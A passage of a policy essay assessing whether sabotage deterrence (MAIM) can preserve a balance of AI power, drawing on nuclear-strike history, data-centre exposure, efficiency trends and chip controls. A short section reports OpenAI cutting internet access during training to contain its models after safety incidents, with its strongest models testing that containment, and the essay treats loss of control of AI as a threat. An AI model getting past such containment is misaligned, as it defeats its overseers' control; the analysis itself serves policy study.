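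Abecassis accepts that a cautious government might hold back if it thought failure likely enough, even when racing had the higher expected value. But if denial is too weak, the trailing state must also threaten punishment, which raises the risk of a wider war. The case for MAIM as a relatively safe form of deterrence therefore depends on how long sabotage can delay a programme.

### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

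Nuclear programmes provide the closest historical evidence. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb.

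The more favourable finding rests on very few cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), the same two researchers count two peacetime raids since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq and Syria. Each country had concentrated its facilities in one place.

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route to nuclear weapons, but also triggered a covert weapons programme. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The raid may even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer, and nobody can give a reliable figure for any delay, because Iraq had no weapons programme to slow down at the time.

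Of the attacks in this record, Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria came closest to stopping a programme completely. Syria relied heavily on foreign help, and no evidence has emerged that it rebuilt the plant. Supplier countries can add to the effect of an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France refused to give Iraq any more nuclear assistance after the attack on Osirak.

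Braut-Hegghammer suggests in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that a state with only an early nuclear programme may find rebuilding too expensive and difficult after an attack. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its elites have more invested in continuing. An attack may also drive its work underground and give the attackers a false sense of security. A leading AI state would have an advanced programme and its own experts, so this pattern suggests that sabotage is more likely to delay its programme than to stop it.

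The most recent test is Iran, where Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. US intelligence had thought that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes it raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need, measured between the midpoints of the two estimates.

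Other estimates vary widely. An early US Defense Intelligence Agency report put the setback at only a few months (described in Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* records the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years and the Israel Atomic Energy Commission's "many years". A year later, the Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai (2026) estimated three to five years in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things, since restoring a whole enrichment industry takes longer than making one bomb from whatever survived.

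The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. After two months of fighting, the US estimate of nine months to a year had not changed. According to Arab News, this was probably because American attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets and few major nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily and safely destroy. Inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

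By November 2026, international inspectors had not visited the bombed sites for almost a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). They did not know exactly where to find another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

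The United States and Israel also believe that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, near its Natanz plant. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) cites an estimate that the halls are at least 100 metres down. The heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres. Construction at the site accelerated sharply in 2026, according to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026). The attacks delayed the programme by some months, but the attackers lost much of their knowledge of it, so another delay would be harder to achieve and to measure.

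Even so, there was no sign by late 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, that Iran had built a bomb. The intelligence estimate of nine months to a year assumes that Iran's leaders decide to build one and that nobody interrupts them, so physical damage alone doesn't explain why Iran still had no bomb. Its leaders may not have decided to build one, may have feared another attack, or may have been interrupted by the fighting. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that US officials believe the new supreme leader wants nuclear weapons much more than his father did, but that much of their evidence dates from before the 2026 war.

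### Where the comparison with AI fails

Software is easier to recover than a nuclear plant. A saved copy of a model preserves years of work through an attack, somewhat as Iran's hidden uranium does. A developer can also easily duplicate the model, which Iran cannot do with its uranium, and keep the copies in many places.

Skilled people are harder to replace. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector quoted in Arab News, argues that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists destroyed practical know-how, even though the knowledge survived. AI companies also depend on know-how, but as AI systems do more of the research, some of that know-how will exist in models that can be copied.

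Chips might be a more serious weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The effect would resemble Iraq's loss of French help after 1981, but it would come faster because AI developers constantly need new chips. Whether blocking the supply would preserve parity depends on which state relied on it more.

A delay of a few months also matters more in an AI race than it did with Iran. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iran, so it was not racing to build them first. If two AI rivals are six months apart, a six-month delay could erase the lead. The modest effects that Kreps and Fuhrmann found might matter between such close competitors.

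However, Iraq, Syria and Iran could not do comparable damage to the nuclear programmes of the states that attacked them, so their cases resemble the row of the table in which only one side loses progress. China and the United States could sabotage each other's AI programmes, but none of these nuclear cases involved prolonged mutual sabotage between equals. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but never did.

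AI data centres also earn money and support the rest of the economy, so a government would have reason to rebuild them even if it had given up on dominance. If it later changed its mind, it could use the rebuilt centres to pursue dominance again.

### What repeated disruption could still achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without halting a programme. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on hardening its projects, even if no attack comes, and that leaves less for research.

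The formula for the value of racing left out losses of this kind. Suppose that racing under threat of sabotage uses up 10% of the pie every year until the leading state succeeds. Racing then becomes worse than a freeze once sabotage can delay success by about 12 years. If it uses up 20% a year, a delay of about eight years is enough. Yearly losses can therefore make delay a deterrent, but only if the delay is much longer than the months that US intelligence attributes to the strikes on Iran. The trailing state also has to protect its own projects, because the leading state stays ahead if both lose the same fraction of their research effort.

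Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that limited attacks warn a rival, and that if it responds by hardening its projects and refusing to negotiate, it confirms its hostile intentions and gives other states grounds for stronger measures. They do not believe that a state expecting this response would keep pursuing dominance at all costs.

In September 2025, proponents of MAIM compared it to the American campaign against Iran, which has since become a discouraging example. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July 2026, US intelligence analysts judged that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position and that the two countries were stuck in an indefinite state between peace and war. Iran presumably understood that its enemies were serious, and it still did not give way. Croucher notes that the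 Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect sabotage to steer a rival towards less risky methods. A government has a reason to choose slower research under human direction if it knows that fully autonomous AI research will provoke attacks and the slower kind will not. That would reduce the danger of losing control of the AI even if the leading state never stopped advancing.

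Attacks have often made states pursue nuclear technology more secretively. Iraq began a covert weapons programme after the attack on its Osirak reactor, and Iran appears to have moved its centrifuges under a mountain. Osirak was under international monitoring and, according to the Belfer Center brief, was meant to develop expertise rather than to make plutonium for bombs. Israel bombed it anyway, so Iraq had little reason to think that working in the open would protect its programme.

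Sabotage could push AI developers towards safer methods only if the attackers left the safer work alone. A trailing state might find that difficult if the safer work was also making its rival steadily stronger.

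## Will AI projects remain open to sabotage?

The threat of sabotage would have to last through many generations of chips, algorithms and security to protect a trailing state's share of power for decades. In late 2026 the largest AI projects were very exposed to sabotage, but several trends could change that within a few years.

### What makes projects vulnerable now

The biggest data centres are too large to hide. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with about 946. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and often infers their power from the cooling equipment visible outside.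 A government with spy satellites can presumably do better.

A single site also holds a lot of value. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the capital cost of the Colossus 2 data centre at $35.8 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that few companies can make the chips needed to re-equip one after it is destroyed.

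Laboratory security is harder to judge from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja call it "remarkably lax" at most AI companies. Wildeford and Delaney agree and think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Both judgements date from 2025, and neither rests on published tests of the companies' defences.

These weaknesses will probably last a few years because hardening is expensive, but the expense doesn't justify expecting them to last for decades, especially if hardening gets cheaper.

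### Burial and dispersal

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that putting a leading AI project's data centre underground is impractical. It would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data centre, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, some of it diverted from chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small one. Insiders and hackers could still gain access, and rivals could sabotage the project during the years of construction or threaten something else its owner valued.

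The paper gives no source for its time and cost figures. At $300 billion, a buried site would cost more than eight times as much as Colossus 2. If an open site took one year to build, a buried one would take at least three. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the record would rise about elevenfold during the two extra years, and according to the paper, enlarging an existing buried site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult.

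Companies in 2026 were still building in the open. Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2,263 megawatts. Such visible projects are only weak evidence that others aren't being built underground, since Epoch AI's tracker relies on satellite images and permits and would probably miss a secret underground site.

Spreading training across smaller sites might be easier. Epoch AI says data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Ten sites of 95 megawatts would match Colossus 2, and an attacker would have to locate and disable most of them. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could move training elsewhere after losing one facility. However, sites that train a single model together must keep exchanging data, and the links between them would slow the work and give attackers another target.

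### Falling computing needs

Both routes become more practical as projects shrink. Developers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means they need less computation to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

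Suppose that some dangerous capability needs the whole of Colossus 2 today. After three years at that rate it would need

946 ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.4 megawatts,

or less than half a percent of the site. Nobody would need an enormous cavern to bury that.

Other estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the post thought the new range was too high, partly because developers tune later models to the benchmarks, but also thought threefold was too low. At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm alone have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

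| Yearly efficiency gain | Power needed after three years | Time until the need falls below 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 431 MW | 8.6 years |
| 3-fold | 35 MW | 2.0 years |
| 6-fold | 4.4 MW | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 0.2 MW | 10 months |

Even in the top row, the power needed for the capability drops below Epoch AI's 100-megawatt level in under nine years. The table also leaves out better chips, which do more computation with the same power.

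One objection is that a small project may not get the full benefit of these gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in big ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the total gain it measures to two innovations of this kind.

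A 4.4-megawatt site is still powerful, which weakens the objection here. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, it would hold the equivalent of about 5,100 H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips. If each ran at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That exceeds the scale at which Davidson's example shows the full benefit, though future improvements might need even larger runs.

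Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that training already takes less compute than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had usually been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability.

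On the same assumptions about chips, 10²⁶ operations spread over 90 days would take about 27 megawatts, or 3% of Colossus 2's power. A model close to the frontier could therefore be trained at a site that a satellite analyst might overlook. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that covert projects would be easier than one plan for such an agreement had assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

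The figure describes only most models, so the strongest may have used more, as a third user in that discussion noted. It also leaves out the many experiments developers run before a final training run, and the large population of AIs that an intelligence recursion would need working at once. Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### A fixed red line and a moving one

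As AI tasks come to need less computing power, some red lines become harder to enforce than others. Suppose two states agree that neither may build an AI able to do a certain task, such as running AI research without human help. At first only the owner of a giant site can cross that line, so each state has a handful of places to watch. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a 4.4-megawatt site is enough three years later. The agreed threat of sabotage is the same, but the number of possible targets has grown from a few to thousands.

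A threshold for sabotage is easier to enforce over time if it moves with the frontier, so that a state attacks any project about to pull far ahead of all others. Large sites benefit from the same efficiency gains as the small site, which therefore remains three years behind the largest ones. Pulling ahead still takes exceptional computing power, which is why *Against racing to AGI* allows that frontier projects may remain large and fairly easy to monitor.

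Which red line is better depends on the danger. A line set relative to the frontier suits the danger of dominance, which comes from a gap between states. A line set at a fixed capability suits loss of control, which depends on what the AI can do, regardless of who builds it or how far behind they are. MAIM's advocates prefer to draw the line at an intelligence recursion, which is closer to a fixed capability, and the ability to carry one out will probably spread to smaller sites.

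A frontier line also has a weakness that appears only if deterrence succeeds. If nobody dares to train a stronger model, the frontier stops moving and the line becomes fixed. Three years into such a freeze, again assuming sixfold gains a year, a state with an ordinary commercial site the size of Colossus 2 would have 216 times the computing power it needed to match the frozen frontier. It could then quickly go well beyond that level, perhaps before its rivals could respond.

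### Tighter security and better AI on both sides

OpenAI has already closed one possible route into its projects. After a series of safety incidents, it announced in October 2026 that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents the isolation as a way to contain the models, and the company has its strongest models test the containment continually.

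Isolating an AI to contain it also makes its training run harder to attack remotely, though it does nothing about missiles or chip shortages and little about disloyal staff. But such isolation is hard to reconcile with MAIM's limits on hardening, because a rival cannot easily tell containment from hardening. A developer that gave up containment to reassure the rival would increase the risk of losing control of its AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains a similar tension, since it also urges developers to protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

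AI could tighten security much further. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a leading project might set so many AIs to finding and fixing software flaws that even a major government would struggle to break in. AI-assisted surveillance of staff and facilities could also make covert sabotage harder. The paper adds that states with strong cyber forces have rarely carried out very damaging cyberattacks, even in wartime.

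The same skills help attackers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a test on a simulated computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. The AI agents tested could complete it only with a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Attackers can therefore improve their chances by using more computing power. A practice network is probably easier to defeat than a project whose owner expects an attack, so the result is better evidence of the direction of change than of whether a state could break into a leading laboratory.

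These two effects need not cancel out. Suppose each side's project contains 200 exploitable flaws. The owner's AI finds some, which the owner repairs, and the rival's AI then searches for the rest. If the two searches are independent, the number of openings for the rival is 200 × (share the owner misses) × (share the rival finds). The percentages below are invented.

| Leading state's AI finds | Trailing state's AI finds | Openings in the leading state's project | Openings in the trailing state's project |
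|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32 | 32 |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 80% | 8 | 38 |
| 99.5% | 80% | 0.8 | 39.8 |

If both states' AIs get equally better at finding flaws, each state will have fewer ways to sabotage the other, because each repairs the flaws it finds in its own project. If only the leading state's AI improves, its project becomes harder to sabotage while its rival's remains vulnerable. The trailing state is even worse off if the two AIs' searches overlap so much that its weaker AI finds only flaws the stronger one also finds, because it then has none left to exploit. However, an attacker may need only one flaw, and developers constantly write new code and may not repair every flaw in time.

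Even a short lead can matter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months. If a state relied on open-weight models, a rival with closed ones would have about half a year to repair its systems before facing an equally skilled attacker. Developers also have better models than they have released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, the latest well ahead of its best public one.

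The leading state also has more computing power, so it can run more agents in attack and defence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Physical attack, however, is a greater threat to the United States than to its rivals, because most of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are there and offer conspicuous targets. A trailing state that lost the contest in cyberspace could still threaten buildings, power supplies and chip deliveries, though it would then depend on the more dangerous kinds of attack.

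### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

States could try to keep AI projects open to sabotage by agreeing not to protect them too well. Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty limited each country to two sites with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. Because both countries remained open to nuclear retaliation, neither could expect to strike first and survive.

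The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years largely because the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up did not work well. An attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months.

Cheating was also slow and easy to detect, because a nationwide defence needed huge radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph. In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived the dispute because one radar could not protect a country against thousands of warheads.

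By 2001 those conditions had weakened. The Soviet Union no longer existed, American interceptor technology had improved, and Washington was worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to the treaty. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that December, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Russia objected but had little leverage to stop it. Russia also had no urgent need to do so, because its arsenal could still overwhelm the few dozen interceptors that the United States later deployed.

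An agreement to leave AI projects exposed would share one of the treaty's advantages. If burying a leading project really costs hundreds of billions of dollars, states would give up little by promising not to do it. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader who defends MAIM suggests that states might also agree to keep their computing power centralised. The reader thinks a state could enforce part of the agreement alone, by threatening to attack any large underground data centre that a rival tried to build.

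The other advantages would fade. Missile-defence radars stayed large, but the size of an AI project needed for a given capability shrinks over time, and a rival could check for a forbidden 946-megawatt project in a cavern much more easily than for a 4-megawatt one in a basement. Security also has uses that missile defence never had. Companies need it against criminals, and states need it against countries outside the agreement. The United States and China could not easily stay open to sabotage by each other without also being open to sabotage by others, much as the ABM Treaty left the United States exposed to North Korea as well as to Russia.

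Withdrawing from an agreement to limit hardening would also be more dangerous than the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which left Russia with its deterrent. A trailing AI state might lose its only means of stopping its rival once the rival had finished hardening. It would know how long it had left to strike if the agreement required six months' notice, but would have to watch constantly for secret preparations if no notice were required.

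### How long the exposure could last

*Against racing to AGI* concludes that a deterrence regime "is likely to be temporary", mainly because algorithms, chips and methods of distributed training improve even if nobody gathers computing power in one place. Attacks on the biggest data centres would slow progress at the frontier, but developers could eventually advance past that frontier without such sites.

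This argument assumes that efficiency keeps improving while rivals hold the largest projects back. The evidence that many gains depend on scale gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Researchers who cannot run very large experiments may discover fewer of the most important techniques. If so, a regime that stopped those experiments would also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. If the yearly gain fell from sixfold to 1.3-fold, it would take about 20 years, instead of three, before a 4.4-megawatt site could produce a capability that had needed 946 megawatts.

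Even 20 years is probably an overestimate, because chips would keep improving for commercial reasons, ordinary crime would push companies to tighten their security, and a leading state might disperse its projects long before they became small. The judgement that the regime would be temporary therefore seems right, but whether it lasts three years or fifteen matters a great deal to a trailing state. If that state expects its ability to sabotage to fade, it has reason to bargain early, while it can still use the threat to win concessions.

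## How power can shift without crossing a red line

Even if AI projects remained vulnerable to sabotage for decades, a trailing state could still lose most of its share of power. MAIM's advocates propose an intelligence recursion as the red line, but a state can grow faster than its rival without starting one. It can put permitted AI to work in more factories and offices, run it on more chips, and use it to speed up research that people still direct.

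### Twenty years of permitted growth

In the earlier example, two states produce 60 and 40 units of output. If their growth rates double, to 20% a year for the leading state and 10% for the trailing one, the trailing state's share falls to about 10% in 20 years instead of nearly 40 years. By then the two states produce about 2,300 and 269 units. The trailing state has lost most of its share even though its output has grown nearly sevenfold and neither state has attacked a data centre or crossed a red line.

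Power shifts because the two states grow at different rates. If the leading state's output grows 20% a year and its rival's grows 10%, the ratio between them rises about 9% a year (1.20 ÷ 1.10) and doubles about every eight years. The table keeps the leading state's growth at 20% and varies the trailing state's.

| Trailing state's yearly growth | Its share after 10 years | Its share after 20 years |
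|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 19% | 38% | 36% |
| 15% | 30% | 22% |
| 10% | 22% | 10% |

With a difference of one percentage point, the trailing state loses four points of share in 20 years, which might still count as share stability. A difference of five points nearly halves its share.

The bargaining model suggests why a trailing state might let this happen. If the state's chance of winning a war falls at the same rate as its share, that chance drops from 0.40 to 0.38 in the first year. This is still well above 0.31, the level below which no offer could have kept the peace in the worked case.

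A government that looked further ahead might reach a different answer. In the worked case, the trailing state's shrinking shares are worth about 2.6 in total, while fighting at the outset is worth 3.2. The leading state could make up the difference by handing over about 7% of the pie each year at first, but a ban on recursion does not require it to. The model also counts only shares, not absolute wealth. A government whose people were on course to become seven times richer might not risk a war just because its rival was growing faster.

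### Where assistance turns into recursion

Abecassis, writing for MIRI, sets three tests for a red line. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and other states must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line the main flaw in MAIM.

AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, so a state can advance by "salami slicing", taking steps too small for any one of them to justify retaliation. Suppose each new model makes a laboratory's research 20% faster than the last. After thirteen such models, the research is more than ten times faster, but no single release looks like the start of a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a tenfold speedup as momentous because it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

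"Superintelligence Strategy" defines a recursion as *fully* autonomous research, which leaves room for a state to gain power without starting one. If AIs did 90% of the work on a project at 100 times human speed, and people did the remaining 10% at their usual pace, a project that once took 100 days would take 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of machine work, or about a ninth of the time. People would still take part at every stage, so the state could truthfully deny that it had begun a recursion.

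Abecassis raises another problem with drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research. Developers improve their models broadly, and a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill, and they often extend a model's abilities after its initial training by training it further or connecting it to tools. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. To forbid research ability, it would in practice have to forbid the best general models, along with the economic gains that MAIM is meant to leave alone.

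Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten an attack over a red line if it needs the inspections to tell whether the line has been crossed.

MIRI proposes instead to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor that more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for other benefits of AI. Such a line would also slow unequal growth directly, because the leading state's extra growth depends on the same chips, which a line at recursion would not restrict.

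### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested this threshold by taking down the US power grid. Laws also rely on loose words such as "reasonable", and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that tax law, which avoids such words, is particularly fragile. They accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful, but think states could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks about how each would respond to specific developments.

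This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM cannot work at all without a precise line. A leading state unsure of its rival's tolerance might well hesitate to open a fully automated laboratory. The comparison with the power grid is weaker for small steps. Everyone notices a blackout on the day it happens, whereas research that gets 20% faster gives a rival no obvious moment to respond. Each time a step goes unanswered, the leading state also concludes that the line is further away. The trailing state could correct that impression in talks, but only if it was prepared to object to something it had already tolerated.

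Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones, and to leave alone data centres that only run AI services for consumers. Even a clear distinction would not solve the problem of unequal growth, because the better both sides keep to it, the more safely the leading state can expand its ordinary use of AI.

### How far one country could pull ahead

Tom Davidson examines the most extreme version of this drift in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He considers whether the leading AI country could produce almost all of the world's output, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage, without aggression and without breaking any international norm.

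If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares never change. Davidson's argument starts from the possibility that growth itself speeds up. Once AI and robots can do most work, a country can invest its output in more labour, which produces more output to invest. Davidson represents this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *Y*(*t*) its output after *t* years, and *k* a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the larger one pulls away even if both use the same technology equally well.

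The right-hand column below shows the formula's results for the two states with 60 and 40 units, with *k* set so that they initially grow at 5% and 3.3% a year.

| Year | Trailing state's share, steady growth of 20% and 10% | Trailing state's share, growth that rises with size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 22% | 33% |
| 15 | 15% | 25% |
| 18 | 12% | 14% |
| 19 | 11% | 8% |

The formula makes the leading state's output infinite in year 20, which is impossible in a real economy, so the last rows show only the general pattern. The trailing state loses seven percentage points of share in the first ten years and 25 in the next nine, so it could learn little from the mild losses of the first decade about how large the later ones would be.

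Davidson calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth very much. Davidson also argues that countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely with each other. It would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies together already exceed it. Cutting off trade would be costly because no country makes everything it needs, but a leading country could separate its economy gradually or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

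Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the past century. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how to copy it. AI also needs factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. Competing American companies would therefore want to sell their AI's services to foreign manufacturers, such as German ones, who would then build the new machines in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many profitable sales.

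Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. The most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A working ban on recursion would make it harder for a leading state to keep its research secret. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would hold the important secrets. People who take part in the research can sell what they know, publish it or take it to another employer. By keeping people involved, sabotage deterrence would help trailing states keep up, though it would not limit growth itself. This protection would weaken as AIs took over more of the research that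 the ban still allowed.

MAIM would add the threat of military intervention, which Forethought's analysis leaves out. But that threat applies to a dash for superintelligence, and a red line around AI research would not cover a leading state that outgrew its rivals through trade policy and investment. Nor would it cover a state that used a temporary lead to claim resources in space, which could make the lead permanent because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

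### Relative power in a multipolar strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy", and in a table of policy options they contrast a "multipolar regime with responsible states" with a unipolar one. Yet one of the plan's three parts is competitiveness, which an appendix on measuring success puts under the heading "Improve relative power over other states". A state can gain relative power only if its rivals lose it.

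The two measures under that heading are less clearly at odds with a multipolar world. They are the percentage of high-end AI chips a state manufactures domestically and the percentage of its GDP that comes from AI. All states could raise the GDP percentage at once. They could all raise the chip percentage too if it means the share of a state's own chips that it makes at home, but not if it means a share of the world's supply. The paper also expresses hope that growing wealth will make states value economic interdependence more, and it proposes that they eventually share the benefits of a jointly supervised superintelligence. Read charitably, it recommends that every state compete within limits that prevent any of them from winning outright.

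Economic competition can slowly undo the balance of power even if no state crosses a red line. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan to the Cold War combination of deterrence, non-proliferation and containment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union fell behind economically while its nuclear deterrent remained intact. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI chips to become the "currency" of economic power, and states with more chips to outcompete the rest.

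The paper's prediction that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" raises a further problem. If it is correct, a trailing state will not care much whether the disadvantage came from a recursion or from 20 years of better investment, so successful competition may provoke the sabotage that the plan is meant to confine to reckless projects. If trailing states will instead tolerate a large disadvantage, deterrence will not preserve their shares of power.

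The shift in power need not favour the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where nearly all high-end AI chips are made, could turn a decisive Western advantage in chips into a Chinese one. An invasion would be an act of war, but it would not cross a red line that covers only AI research.

### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States was already using trade rules to limit China's access to computing power in 2026. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes a gap that had let Chinese companies use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time on data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, says it wants to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way (BIS 2026).

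According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US export rules use for chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them, or less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

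The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Just before each release, its newest model would then be at least a year old instead of six months. A US regulation would therefore set Moonshot back by as long as Delaney's second premise expects Chinese sabotage to set back American AI.

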